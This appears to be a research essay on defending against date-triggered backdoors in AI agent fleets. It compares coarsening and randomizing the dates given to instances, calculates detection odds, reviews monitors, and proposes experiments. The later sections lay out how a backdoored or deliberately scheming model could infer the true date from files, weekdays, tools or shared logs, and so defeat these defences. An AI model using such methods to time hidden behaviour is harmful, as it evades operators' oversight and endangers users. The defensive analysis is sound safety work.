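Pika and colleagues measured the damage from cutting every timestamp to the month or the year in three public logs of hospital events. The events stayed in order, but only because the rows were already sorted. Software that used only the order of events reconstructed the hospitals' procedures exactly as before, but estimates of durations changed.

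They also shortened only the admission and discharge dates to the year in a log of sepsis patients, leaving all other timestamps exact. This altered 21% of events but put some of them in the wrong order. The estimated average length of a case was off by 646%, far more than when they had coarsened every timestamp. The error arose partly because the software skipped cases whose events no longer fit the expected sequence.

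A deployed agent will usually get the same mixture of vague and exact dates. Its system prompt might give only the month, while the emails and files it handles have full timestamps. If the operator rounds July 20 down to July 1, an email from July 10 appears to come from the future.

Coarsening can't keep instances from firing together, and the privacy precedent helps explain why. A common privacy standard called *k-anonymity* requires each record to be indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others. Coarsening helps meet this standard by giving more people the same date. That protects patients, but a shared date is what lets instances fire together. Instances that run on the same day already share a date, and coarsening makes them share it with instances that run on other days of the same month, year or decade.

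Withholding, freezing and coarsening the date all treat every instance the same way, so if the stated date satisfies a trigger in one instance, it satisfies the same trigger in every other instance running at that moment. Withholding and freezing can still prevent the backdoor from firing at all, but if they fail, they fail in all of those instances at once. To prevent simultaneous failure, the date has to differ between instances, for example by a random offset. Google Cloud suggests a similar shift for the dates in each person's records, because it hides the true dates but preserves their order and the intervals between them.

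If a backdoor applies its condition literally and treats a vague date as the first day of its period, giving only the month or year blocks the single-day trigger for July 14 but no other trigger. Giving only the decade also blocks the year trigger. No level of precision permanently blocks the threshold trigger. Each date in the table is given to all instances at once.

| Date the model receives | Year trigger: 2027 | Threshold trigger: July 14, 2027, or later | Single-day trigger: July 14, 2027 |
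|---|---|---|---|
| True date | Active January 1 to December 31, 2027 | Active from July 14, 2027 | Active on July 14, 2027 |
| No date | No date to match; effect of the default year untested | No date to match; effect of the default year untested | No date to match; effect of the default year untested |
| Date frozen before 2027 | Never active, unless someone moves the date into 2027 | Never active, unless someone moves the date to July 14, 2027, or later | Never active, unless someone moves the date to that exact day |
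| Month | Active January 1 to December 31, 2027 | Active from August 1, 2027 | Never active |
| Year | Active January 1 to December 31, 2027 | Active from January 1, 2028 | Never active |
| Decade | Never active | Active from January 1, 2030 | Never active |

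## Giving different instances different dates

*Randomizing* means giving each instance the true date plus a random number of days, called its *offset*, which can be negative. On July 20, 2027, one instance might receive February 3, 2027, and another November 11, 2027. Both dates then advance by one day every day. A threshold trigger still eventually activates in every instance, but at different times. There are no experiments on this, so estimates of how well it would work have to come from calculation.

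### How fast instances cross the trigger date

Let *t* be the true date, *X* an instance's offset in days, and *D* the date on which a threshold trigger becomes active. The stated date is *t* + *X*. The share of instances whose stated date has reached *D* is therefore

F(t) = P(t + X ≥ D)

With no randomizing, *X* is always zero, and the share jumps from 0 to 100% on day *D*. Now suppose *X* is equally likely to take any value from *w* days back to *w* days ahead. The share stays at zero until *w* days before *D*, then rises in a straight line and reaches 100% *w* days after *D*:

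F(t) = (t − D + w) / 2w

For example, suppose a million instances have date offsets of up to 365 days either way, and the trigger date is January 1, 2030. The first instances reach the trigger date at the start of 2029, and about 1,370 more (a million divided by 730) reach it each day. Half have reached it by January 1, 2030, and the rest reach it during 2030.

Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone notices when an instance first fires. The chance that nobody notices any of the first day's 1,370 failures is 0.999^1,370, or about 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of at least one detection. By the end of the second day, the chance of at least one detection is 94%.

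On average, about 1,000 instances fire before someone notices one. If people then take a week to withdraw the model, another 9,600 or so fire in the meantime, for a total of about 1% of the fleet. Without randomizing, the whole million could fire on New Year's Day. A wider range of offsets reduces only the number that fire during that week, because the number that fire before the first detection depends on how noticeable each failure is.

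These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The backdoor applies its condition literally and responds only to the stated date.
- The same million instances run throughout, work every day, and keep offsets that were chosen independently.
- The operator started randomizing before 2029.
- One person's chance of noticing doesn't depend on anyone else's.
- Whoever notices recognizes a backdoor instead of dismissing it as an ordinary error.

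If an operator began randomizing on December 5, 2026, and the trigger date was January 1, 2027, every instance set at least 27 days ahead, or 46% of the fleet, would pass the trigger date immediately. The operator doesn't know the trigger date and so can't rule this out. It would be safer to start every instance at the true date and let the dates drift apart over a year.

### When nobody notices the first failures

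Detections are unlikely to be independent, since some companies watch their agents closely and others hardly at all. Suppose the million instances belong to 1,000 companies with 1,000 instances each. Each company has a 1-in-1,000 chance of employing someone who would spot the problem every time, and otherwise it misses every case. The chance of detection in any single instance is the same as before, but the chance of at least one detection on the first day falls from 75% to about 53%. Even after the backdoor has fired in all million instances, the chance that anyone has detected it is only 63%, because there is a 37% chance that no company employs such a person.

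In an extreme case, every company relies on the same monitoring software, which either recognizes this malicious action or doesn't. If there is a 0.1% chance that it does, the chance of detection is 0.1% on the first day and stays at 0.1% as more instances fail. Staggering the failures gives people more time but no new information, because software that misses the first failure will also miss the rest.

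The example is also weaker if the backdoor is silent. Even when Pallakonda and colleagues made the output of the SilentCall models highly random, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned the malicious call. If each theft has a one-in-a-million chance of being noticed, the chance that anyone notices on the first day is only 0.14%. By January 1, 2030, the backdoor would have fired in half a million instances, and the chance that anyone had noticed would be only 39%.

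An automated monitor improves these odds, but the early failures can be hard to find among false alarms. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend flagged the malicious calls, but also 1.73% of the legitimate ones. If each of a million instances makes one legitimate call a day, the monitor would raise about 17,300 false alarms on the first day, alongside 1,370 real ones. An investigator might still find the pattern quickly if all the malicious calls upload data to the same address, as in SilentCall.

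### Dates in the past or in the future

An operator could use only offsets into the past, so that no instance would fire before the date the attacker chose. With offsets of up to 730 days back, 1,370 instances would still cross each day, but the first would cross on January 1, 2030, and half would have crossed a year later.

For a single operator, future dates have no clear advantage. With either design, about 1,000 instances fire before someone notices, and more fire while people respond. Future dates only move this a year earlier. The early warning mainly helps other operators who run the same model with the true date, because they would have up to a year to replace it before all their instances would fire on January 1, 2030. An operator who uses only past dates is instead warned by the failures of those who use the true date.

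Past dates also give the operator time to retire the model. If nobody notices the backdoor and the operator replaces the model on July 1, 2030, the backdoor will have fired in about 25% of instances if all the offsets are into the past, compared with 75% if they go in both directions.

The range of date shifts still has to be wide. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders*, a study of weight-loss drugs, moved the dates in each patient's records back by 1 to 31 days to protect privacy. If a fleet of a million instances used the same range, about 32,000 would reach the trigger date each day, so a week's delay in withdrawing the model would let the backdoor activate in about 226,000 more.

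An operator could combine the two directions by giving customers' instances past dates and running a few isolated instances with future dates. The isolated instances would work on copies of real tasks, and people would read every tool call they made. This would provide the early warning without early harm to customers. It resembles testing the model under future dates before release, which could find the same backdoor sooner.

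### One lasting offset or a new one each session

An instance may exist only for a ten-minute chat, so the operator must decide whether a returning user keeps the same offset or gets a new one each session. With a threshold trigger, the backdoor fires in the same share of sessions on any given day under either policy, but new offsets spread those sessions across more users.

Suppose every user has one session a day and the offsets again range over a year either way. After the first 30 days, the backdoor has fired for about 4% of users if each keeps a lasting offset, and for about 48% if each gets a new offset every day, because every new offset is another chance to get a date that triggers it. If the backdoor deletes a user's files the first time it fires, lasting offsets are much safer.

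A trigger tied to a particular year behaves differently because it switches off when that year ends. The table shows the share of instances with an active trigger when the date offsets are persistent and span two years in total.

| True date | "2030 or later," offsets a year either way | "2030 or later," offsets up to two years back | "2030 only," offsets a year either way | "2030 only," offsets up to two years back |
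|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2029 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| July 1, 2029 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| January 1, 2030 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| July 1, 2030 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| January 1, 2031 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| January 1, 2032 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| January 1, 2033 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The year trigger is never active in more than half the fleet at once, but the period in which at least some instances have an active trigger lasts three years instead of one. Each instance that runs throughout still spends a full year with "2030" as its stated year, so randomizing doesn't reduce the total time the backdoor can act across those instances.

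If the range of offsets is very wide, a backdoor triggered by a particular year will activate in some sessions on almost any day. Suppose the trigger year is 2030 and an operator draws a new offset for each session from a range of five years either way. One year is a tenth of that range, so about a tenth of sessions will have a stated date in 2030. For a model released in December 2026, this would be true from the first day until the end of 2034. In a service with a million sessions a day, the backdoor would activate in about 100,000 of them, starting more than three years before the attacker intended.

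Such a backdoor would at least be easy to find. If the tester draws dates at random from the same ten-year range, 44 sessions give a 99% chance of triggering it at least once. But an operator who tests the model only with the true date, and then randomizes the date for customers, will miss the backdoor and set it off in a tenth of customers' sessions.

Lasting offsets over the same ten years would also give a tenth of the instances a date in 2030 on the day of release. Their backdoors would all trigger together, which randomizing is meant to prevent. A range of a year or two is therefore safer than a range of ten.

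### What date shifting in medical records shows

Hospitals and researchers already use lasting offsets to protect privacy, a method called *date shifting*. In an example from Google Cloud, the software moves all of one user's dates forward by 38 days and all of another's by 84. The sample settings allow offsets of up to 100 days either way and include a secret key, so that a person gets the same offset each time the software runs. An operator could likewise calculate a user's offset from a secret key and the account number, without storing a list of offsets.

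Date shifting could also prevent some of the confusion that coarsening causes. If software shifts every timestamp an agent receives by the same amount, an email from ten days ago still looks ten days old. The software then has to undo the shift whenever the agent books a meeting or schedules a payment. It also has to find every date, including dates in ordinary sentences.

Offsets can preserve the day of the week as well as intervals. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes moving each patient's hospital stays to dates between 2100 and 2200 while keeping the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. Dates that far ahead would be a bad choice for a model because they would immediately satisfy every threshold trigger set for this century. But an operator could keep the weekdays correct by using offsets of whole weeks. With up to 52 weeks either way,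 there are 105 possible offsets, so each week about 9,500 of a million instances would cross the trigger date together.

Preserving the season means more instances cross the trigger date on the same day. If the only offsets are a year back, zero and a year ahead, a third of the fleet crosses on each of three days. Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, suggest a compromise for medical data, in which each offset is a whole number of years plus a small random amount. If that amount were up to a week either way, each third of the fleet would take 15 days to cross, at about 22,000 instances a day.

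Cohen and colleagues also measured how date shifting affects records of almost four million hospital stays in the Paris region. One of their methods shifts all of a patient's dates by a single offset, drawn uniformly from a range, as in the calculation for a fleet of models. Even with offsets of up to 1,000 days either way, an analysis of cancer patients' care gave the same results, because the intervals between each patient's dates hadn't changed. But offsets of more than seven days flattened the winter peaks in admissions for flu and bronchiolitis, because they spread out the recorded dates of patients admitted at about the same time. Randomizing the dates given to model instances is meant to spread out a backdoor's activations in the same way, but it has to change when the instances act, not just the dates in their records.

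The preserved intervals also make the shift easier to undo. With unshifted dates, simulated attackers with access to the whole dataset identified 94% of the patients. A single offset per patient made the records only slightly harder to tell apart. Someone who knows the true date of one event can work out the rest. If a shifted record gives August 20 for an operation that a neighbor knows took place on July 13, the offset is 38 days, and the neighbor can subtract it from the other dates.

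An instance could also work out its offset from a single receipt with an unshifted date, if the user says they bought the item today. If the offset never changed, the instance could save it in its notes and use it in every later session. Changing the offset each session would make the saved value useless, but a date that jumps back and forth between sessions would be a clue that it is being altered.

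### Instances that share information

Agents that share files, memory or messages could defeat the staggering by exposing each other to the trigger year. Suppose 100 agents write their stated dates in a common log, and the backdoor fires when any date in its input has reached 2030. Once the agent whose date is furthest ahead reached 2030, its log entry would trigger the backdoor in all the others. If backdoors do respond to dates in a log, randomizing the dates could do more harm than good.

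With a million instances in 10,000 such groups, and offsets of up to a year either way, about 13% of the groups would fire on the first day and 62% within the first week. The groups would fire almost in unison, a year before the attacker's date. If the operator used only past offsets, they would start firing in the same way on January 1, 2030.

A model with harmful aims of its own could use the log more deliberately, by averaging the dates stated in it. Offsets into the past and future tend to cancel out, so the average of 100 stated dates would usually be within about three weeks of the true date. A shared tool that returns the actual time would give all the agents the exact date.

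The obvious remedy is to give everyone who shares information the same offset. About 14 groups, containing the same 1,370 instances in total, would then cross the trigger date each day. The agents in a group would still fail together, so the company using them would get no warning from its own agents, but their failure would warn other companies. A common offset is also more practical for agents that work together. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* notes that when each patient has a different offset, researchers can't easily study how patients affect each other on a busy day. Agents with different dates would have similar trouble working out which of them had acted first.

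Date offsets would not stagger a backdoor triggered by signals that reach every group at once, such as news headlines.

### When a few failures are enough

The Code Red worm of 2001, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, was a date-triggered attack on machines whose dates differed. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, explains that the worm read each infected machine's own clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, then switched to flooding the White House website with traffic, and went dormant a few days before the month ended. On July 19 it infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

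Almost every copy should have stopped spreading at midnight UTC. But Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) report in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that some machines with the wrong date kept the worm alive and let it spread again on August 1. CERT/CC (2001), a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, had predicted this in late July because it knew many clocks were wrong. By the end of August 1, Moore and colleagues had counted about 275,000 infected addresses.

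The differing clocks helped Code Red because a few active copies were enough to restart it. Randomizing dates would similarly fail against a backdoor that needs to fire only once, such as one that publishes a secret all the agents know. Offsets into the future would only make the leak happen up to a year earlier. Code Red's attack on the White House website, by contrast, needed many machines at once, so widely scattered dates would have weakened it.

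Many owners also did not act on warnings about Code Red until its second outbreak. A software fix had been available since June, and the news heavily covered the worm's expected return. Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of the infected machines every day and found that only 32% had the fix before the worm came back. The share then rose to 64%. Staniford and colleagues inferred from the worm's slower second spread that people had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days between the outbreaks, leaving nearly half unfixed.

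The provider of a closed model can respond much faster, because it can withdraw the model from all its customers at once. An open model is more like Code Red, since every operator has to hear the warning and act on it. So the assumption that people withdraw the model within a week is plausible for a closed model but optimistic for an open one.

The first version of Code Red started its random number generator from the same value on every machine, so every copy tried the same list of addresses and the worm spread slowly. A later version, which infected 359,000 machines, fixed this. If an operator's software also started its generator from the same value everywhere, every instance would get the same "random" offset, and the backdoor would fire in all of them at once.

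### Varying software as a precedent

Computer scientists have long proposed making machines differ so that one attack won't work on all of them. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) modified a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The modified compiler added a random number of unused bytes, between 8 and 64, to some of the blocks of memory a program sets aside. This stopped an attack on a Linux printing program that depended on knowing exactly how far apart two items were in memory. The difference in running time was negligible in the two programs they timed.

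The precedent supports randomizing in general, but the comparison with dates is weak in two respects. First, Forrest and colleagues vary only things that a program's correct behavior doesn't depend on, such as unused bytes. A model needs the date for some of its work, and even a change that shouldn't matter can affect its answers. Second, an attack that depends on one memory layout may never work on a machine with another, but an offset doesn't permanently protect against a threshold trigger, because every instance that keeps running eventually reaches the trigger date.

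Even for ordinary software, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity (2021)* describes the benefit of diversity for computer networks as a rule of thumb that nobody had validated quantitatively.

Cox, Evans and colleagues describe a related method for detecting attacks in *N-Variant Systems*. They run two or more variants of a program on the same input and raise an alarm if the variants behave differently. They build the variants so that an attack that succeeds on one causes a visible problem in another. The defense works even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ, whereas ordinary randomizing can fail if the attacker learns or guesses the random values.

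An operator could adapt this by sending each request to two instances, one with the true date and one with an old fixed date, and comparing their tool calls before executing any. From January 1, 2030, a threshold backdoor would add its malicious call only in the first instance. If the second instance were instead given a date a year ahead, the difference would appear a year earlier but disappear once the true date also reached the trigger.

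Running two instances with different dates and comparing their behavior would catch the first malicious call without waiting for a user to notice damage. It would roughly double the computation required, and it works only if both instances rely on the stated date. Cox and colleagues require their variants to behave identically on normal input, but two instances with different dates often won't. The operator would have to look for differences that matter, such as an upload that only one instance attempts, and ignore differences in wording.

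## Can a model work out the date anyway?

Every version of the defense changes the stated date. A model may also form an *inferred date* when its input states no date or states one it treats as unreliable. The evidence for an inferred date can come from the model's training, the text it is working on, or its tools.

Evidence of the date is more useful for timing an attack if it changes over time. What a model learned in training stays the same throughout its deployment, while files, messages and tools provide new evidence as time passes. Even a model that has worked out the year won't necessarily trigger its backdoor, since the backdoor may respond only to a date written in a particular place.

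### The year learned in training

Van Adrichem and colleagues measure a model's estimate of the current year in two ways. One is to ask the model, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" The average answer is the model's *declared year*.

The other relies on grammar. The researchers give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and look at the verb it expects next. If "was" or "were" is most likely, the model treats 2019 as past. If "is", "are" or "will" is more likely, it treats 2019 as present or future. They repeat this for a range of years, and the *tense-implied year* is the first year *y* for which

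P(past verb | *y*) < P(present or future verb | *y*)

In 13 base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, the year implied by their verb tenses was on average 0.85 years away from the end of their training data. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts text from different periods, was off by 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the verb tenses implied 2022.

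The tense-implied year comes from the text used in the first stage of training, while the declared year appears only later, when developers fine-tune the model on example conversations. Before fine-tuning, OLMo2 7B, an open research model, gave scattered answers that averaged 2016. Afterwards, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller OLMo2 model on conversations with 200 added to the years, and it declared that the year was 2223. Whoever fine-tunes a model can therefore choose the year it will give when it has no other information.

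A stated date changes the year a model declares much more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 1B with a year in its system prompt, then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250 given as the current year. The declared year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and the tense-implied year matched in 1.7%. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model answered 1988 but its verbs still implied 2022. Across all 351 prompts, the tense-implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

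They repeated the test on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families:

| Model | Declared year matched | Tense-implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
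| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model did best, but larger models weren't reliably better, and no model consistently changed both the year it declared and the year its verb tenses implied. Separate edits to the weights of OLMo2 1B changed the declared year and the tense-implied year, but neither edit changed both.

The same split may explain an exchange that Futurism reported, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave the date as January 15, 2026, denied that 2027 was next year, and then corrected itself. The denial could also have been an ordinary slip.

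Freezing or randomizing the date doesn't give a model a consistent belief about the present, because the model keeps traces of the year it learned in training. Those traces can't trigger a backdoor at a chosen date, since the learned year doesn't change as time passes.

A model could also reason that people normally use models for a year or two after the training cutoff, and guess a later year. That guess wouldn't change as time passed. It might also be too early from the start, because models tend to place their own cutoffs too far in the past. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 as giving its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025.

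The exception is an update to the weights, which can change the year the model has learned to assume. The year implied by OLMo2 1B's use of tense moved from 2021 to 2023 when its developers trained it on a second, newer set of text. If a provider kept training a poisoned model on new data and the backdoor survived, the learned year could eventually reach the trigger date. The backdoor would then activate in every instance on the day the provider released the update. Nobody seems to have tested this. A provider could check for it by running the updated model without a date before releasing it.

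### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Freezing the date before the training cutoff makes it conflict with what the model learned in training. Researchers who test models as forecasters have studied this conflict because they want to measure how well a model would have predicted, say, the events of 2021, and they can't do that if it has already learned the outcome.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, instructed DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o to answer as though their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for direct questions about something that had changed, such as who was president, and about 70% of the time for words that had gained new meanings. With a cutoff of 2010, for instance, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.

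The instruction to simulate an earlier knowledge cutoff worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention it. In an example from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 is asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them. A model that answers 2021 is using knowledge from after the cutoff.

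Models that reason at length before answering did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also found that prompting a model to recall relevant facts before it answers improved results, most of all on this type of question.

Newer models can answer as if a false earlier date were true. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models know about a 2025 reform that merged many of Vietnam's wards (local government units). With an ordinary system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the outdated answer for 6% of one group of abolished wards. When the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025, before the reform, every model tested gave only the outdated answer for 80% to 100% of the wards in that group.

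Giving models the true date was less effective at bringing out newer knowledge. With reasoning switched off and the current date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the outdated answer in 68% to 100% of cases. Putting the date in the question worked better, reducing GPT-6's rate of outdated answers by 74 percentage points. So the effect of a date depends on where it appears, and a date in a user's message could matter more than one the operator sets in the system prompt.

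The knowledge that leaks through in these tests comes from before the training cutoff. A model can use it to tell that its stated date is too early, but it needs evidence from after its training to tell that 2030 has arrived.

### Evidence in conversations and files

Ordinary work is full of evidence about the date. Emails have headers with the time they were sent, and log files usually have a timestamp on every line. A software project contains the dates of its changes and the version numbers of the packages it uses. Users mention elections, product launches and their own ages. The templates studied by Zahran and colleagues print the cutoff beside the date. The cutoff is also a clue, and it stays in the prompt if the operator removes only the date line.

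A model can sometimes work out the date of a text that doesn't state one. One of Nicholas Carlini's test questions for language models, *date news headlines*, gives the model an undated list of stories from a technology forum, including one about New Jersey's need for COBOL programmers to handle unemployment claims. The correct answer is April 5, 2020. A model can solve this because its training data covers the events. A model trained in 2026 would not recognize the stories in a list from 2030, and could conclude only that they came from after its cutoff.

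Most clues set an earliest possible date. If a file's last recorded edit was in November 2028, it is now November 2028 or later. Clues that set a latest possible date are less common, but a user might give one by referring to a scheduled event as still to come.

Suppose an agent's training data ends in April 2026, its operator withholds the date, and it assumes that nobody will still be using it after 2035. It could narrow down the year like this:

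| Evidence | Years still possible |
|---|---|
| Training data ends in April 2026 | 2026 to 2035 |
| A file's last edit is from November 2028 | 2028 to 2035 |
| The user asks to move "this week's meeting on Tuesday, March 5" | 2030 |

The user didn't mention a year, but the weekday narrows it down, because a given date moves forward one weekday each year, or two when a leap day falls in between. In this period, March 5 is a Tuesday only in 2030. A less informative weekday, as in "Monday, March 5", would have left both 2029 and 2035. An agent that can run code could check this in one line.

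A backdoor designed to act in "2030 or later" needs only reliable evidence that 2030 has begun, such as one file that someone really edited that year. A backdoor designed to act in "2030 only" also has to rule out later years. Withholding the date therefore protects less against the first trigger than the second, assuming that the backdoor can use this kind of evidence.

The years mentioned in a text can also be misleading evidence of the current date. A project plan written in 2027 may contain a 2030 deadline, and a report on climate targets may mention 2030 repeatedly. A backdoor that fired whenever "2030" appeared would fire on these documents, years before the attacker intended. This would expose it early, so a competent attacker has reason to train it to ignore years that appear in such documents. But the more narrowly the backdoor depends on the line that usually gives the date, the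 easier it is to stop by changing that line.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how accurately models from 2026 infer today's date from such clues. The available examples are older, and in several of them the model rejected good evidence. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user showed the model a security camera picture, and it replied that the year on the picture was wrong. The user played along by claiming to be from the future. The model accepted this and stated with certainty that it was April 2024 and that the user was somehow sending it information from 2025.

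Gemini 3 behaved similarly when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it in November 2025. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that the model insisted the year was 2024 and accused Karpathy of using fake images and search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the year after it got access to live information. A model's disbelief might help the defense for a while, but defenders shouldn't rely on it, because developers have good reason to fix the problem.

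### Evidence from tools

Tools can give the model an exact date. Setting the computer's clock to a false time isn't enough if the model can also reach the internet. Web servers normally send the current date with every page, and a search for the day's news returns articles that contain it. The operator would have to filter the date out of everything the model retrieves, including the text of articles.

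Some tools give the model the date automatically, as OpenAI's web search tool did for the developer in Bogotá. If that developer had been withholding the date as a defense, attaching the tool would have put the true date back into every request.

*Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* describes how a developer found the extra date with two checks, which any operator could repeat whenever a tool or provider changes. First, a short test request grew from 61 tokens to 4,497 when the developer attached the tool. The developer then asked the model whether its context contained any other statement about the current date, and the model quoted the added sentence.

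Agents often fail to use good information about the time. *AgentTime* (2026) cites tests in which agents had to decide whether their information was old enough to look up again, and they still made mistakes when they had timestamps. But acting sensibly on elapsed time is harder than what a backdoor requires, which is only that the model detect that a certain year has arrived.

### Clocks that attackers rebuilt

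The Conficker worm, which began to spread among Windows computers in late 2008, got the date from the responses of popular websites instead of the local clock. Every day, each infected machine used the date to generate a list of website addresses and tried them for new instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list in advance and register one of the addresses, but this worked only if the machines used the same date. Code Red, an earlier worm, relied on the local clock, so it followed the wrong schedule on any machine whose clock was wrong.

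An agent with web access could fetch the date online, as Conficker did. But a backdoored model would have to learn to do this in training, whereas Conficker's author explicitly programmed it to. Anyone monitoring the agent's tool calls could also see the requests.

Web browsers provide a precedent for blurring the time. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that can read secret data by measuring tiny differences in how long a processor takes to fetch something. Browser makers responded by making the clocks available to web pages less precise. But researchers had already shown in 2017 that a page could rebuild a precise clock from a blurred one.

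The method relies on when the blurred clock changes. Suppose the clock advances only every 100 microseconds, and the page can count to 10,000 between two ticks, so each count takes 0.01 microseconds. The page waits for a tick, runs the operation it wants to time, and then counts until the next tick. If it reaches 4,000, the operation took as long as the other 6,000 counts, or 60 microseconds. Browser makers also blocked a feature that let one part of a page count continuously while another part worked, because that made an even better clock.

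A date that gives only the month has the same weakness. An agent that saves the stated month in its notes can detect when "July 2027" changes to "August 2027". If it runs every day, it can infer that today is August 1 and count the days from there. To prevent this, an operator could change the month on a random day chosen separately for each instance, much as some browsers added random variation to their clocks. A frozen date never changes, so it provides no such starting point.

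### Would an inferred date set off a backdoor?

Most experiments on date triggers have used a stated year. SilentCall puts the year in the system prompt. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), the backdoor's trigger is the literal text "Current year: 2024." These experiments show that a stated date can work as a trigger, but not what happens when the model learns the year in another way.

The model may still see the year as text elsewhere, such as in a log file. It may also work out the year and write it down, either in its notes or in the reasoning it produces before an answer. Or it may work out the year without writing it anywhere. The evidence suggests that the text of the year matters a great deal, so a year that the model works out but never writes down is the least likely of these to set off a backdoor trained only on stated dates.

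To study what a backdoor learns to recognize, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, took a small model that was supposed to detect malicious prompts and trained it to approve any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. The backdoor also worked 96% of the time with citations of other RFC documents, but only 17% with similar citations of other organizations' standards. It had mostly learned to react to the letters "RFC" rather than to citations in general. In a different small model, the same training produced a backdoor that reacted to the word "per".

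*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another literal trigger. The backdoored model responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but not to phrases with a related meaning, such as "you are now deployed".

If date backdoors work in the same way, "2030" in a log file might trigger them, while clues that only imply 2030 would not. Nothing in SilentCall's training data taught the model to ignore a year outside the system prompt, so a year in a log file could trigger the backdoor. The upload address in Pallakonda and colleagues' malicious command contains "2026", so any log that recorded the command would also contain the trigger year.

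Research on how models process years supports the same conclusion. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four open models sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. The correct answer became less likely when they blocked the model from using information at the year's position in the text while it processed either the name or the end of the sentence. A year that the model has only inferred has no such position in the text.

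Van Adrichem and colleagues come closest to testing an implied year, although their models had no backdoors. They replaced the year in their unfinished sentences with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which implies 2026. If the models had converted the event into its year, the verbs should have shifted toward the present and future for later events, but they did not. The past tense dominated even for the 2028 Olympics in all four versions of OLMo2 tested.

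In a related test, the researchers found that the early layers of OLMo2 7B represent numbers such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945" much as they represent years. When the researchers copied the representation of such a number into a sentence about a year, the verb changed as expected more than 90% of the time in five layers. The effect faded in later layers. A backdoor that relied on the early representation might therefore react to an invoice number, while one that relied on later layers might react only to real dates.

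These results come mostly from small models, and a stronger model may infer the year from clues much more readily. It may also remove the difficulty by writing down the year it infers. An agent that reasons "March 5 is a Tuesday, so this must be 2030" has put the trigger year into its own context. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) shows that backdoors can be trained to respond to a word in the model's own earlier answer.

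An attacker can also train a backdoor to use indirect evidence from the start, as in the experiment with news headlines. Matsuoka lists content from web pages, emails and tools among the possible triggers. It is not known whether a backdoor trained only on a stated date will also respond to dates the model infers.

### How to test it

Researchers could answer this by varying where the evidence of the year appears in SilentCall's test requests and counting the malicious calls. These conditions would separate the main possibilities:

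| Stated date | Other evidence | What frequent malicious calls would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | The backdoor works normally |
| 2024 | None | The backdoor doesn't depend on the year |
| None | None | A missing date is enough |
| 2024 | Log lines dated 2026 | A year elsewhere overrides the stated one |
| None | Log lines dated 2026 | A year elsewhere is enough if no date competes with it |
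| 2024 | A ticket numbered 2026 | Any "2026" is enough, even if it isn't a date |
| None | A meeting this week on Thursday, March 5 | The backdoor responds to an implied year |
| None | The same meeting, after the model has written down the year | The backdoor needs the year in writing |

"Thursday, March 5" points to 2026 because that date occurs in no other year from 2021 to 2036. If the models made malicious calls with no date and no other evidence of the year, the other tests without a stated date would show little, and the researchers would have to rely on the tests where the stated year is 2024.

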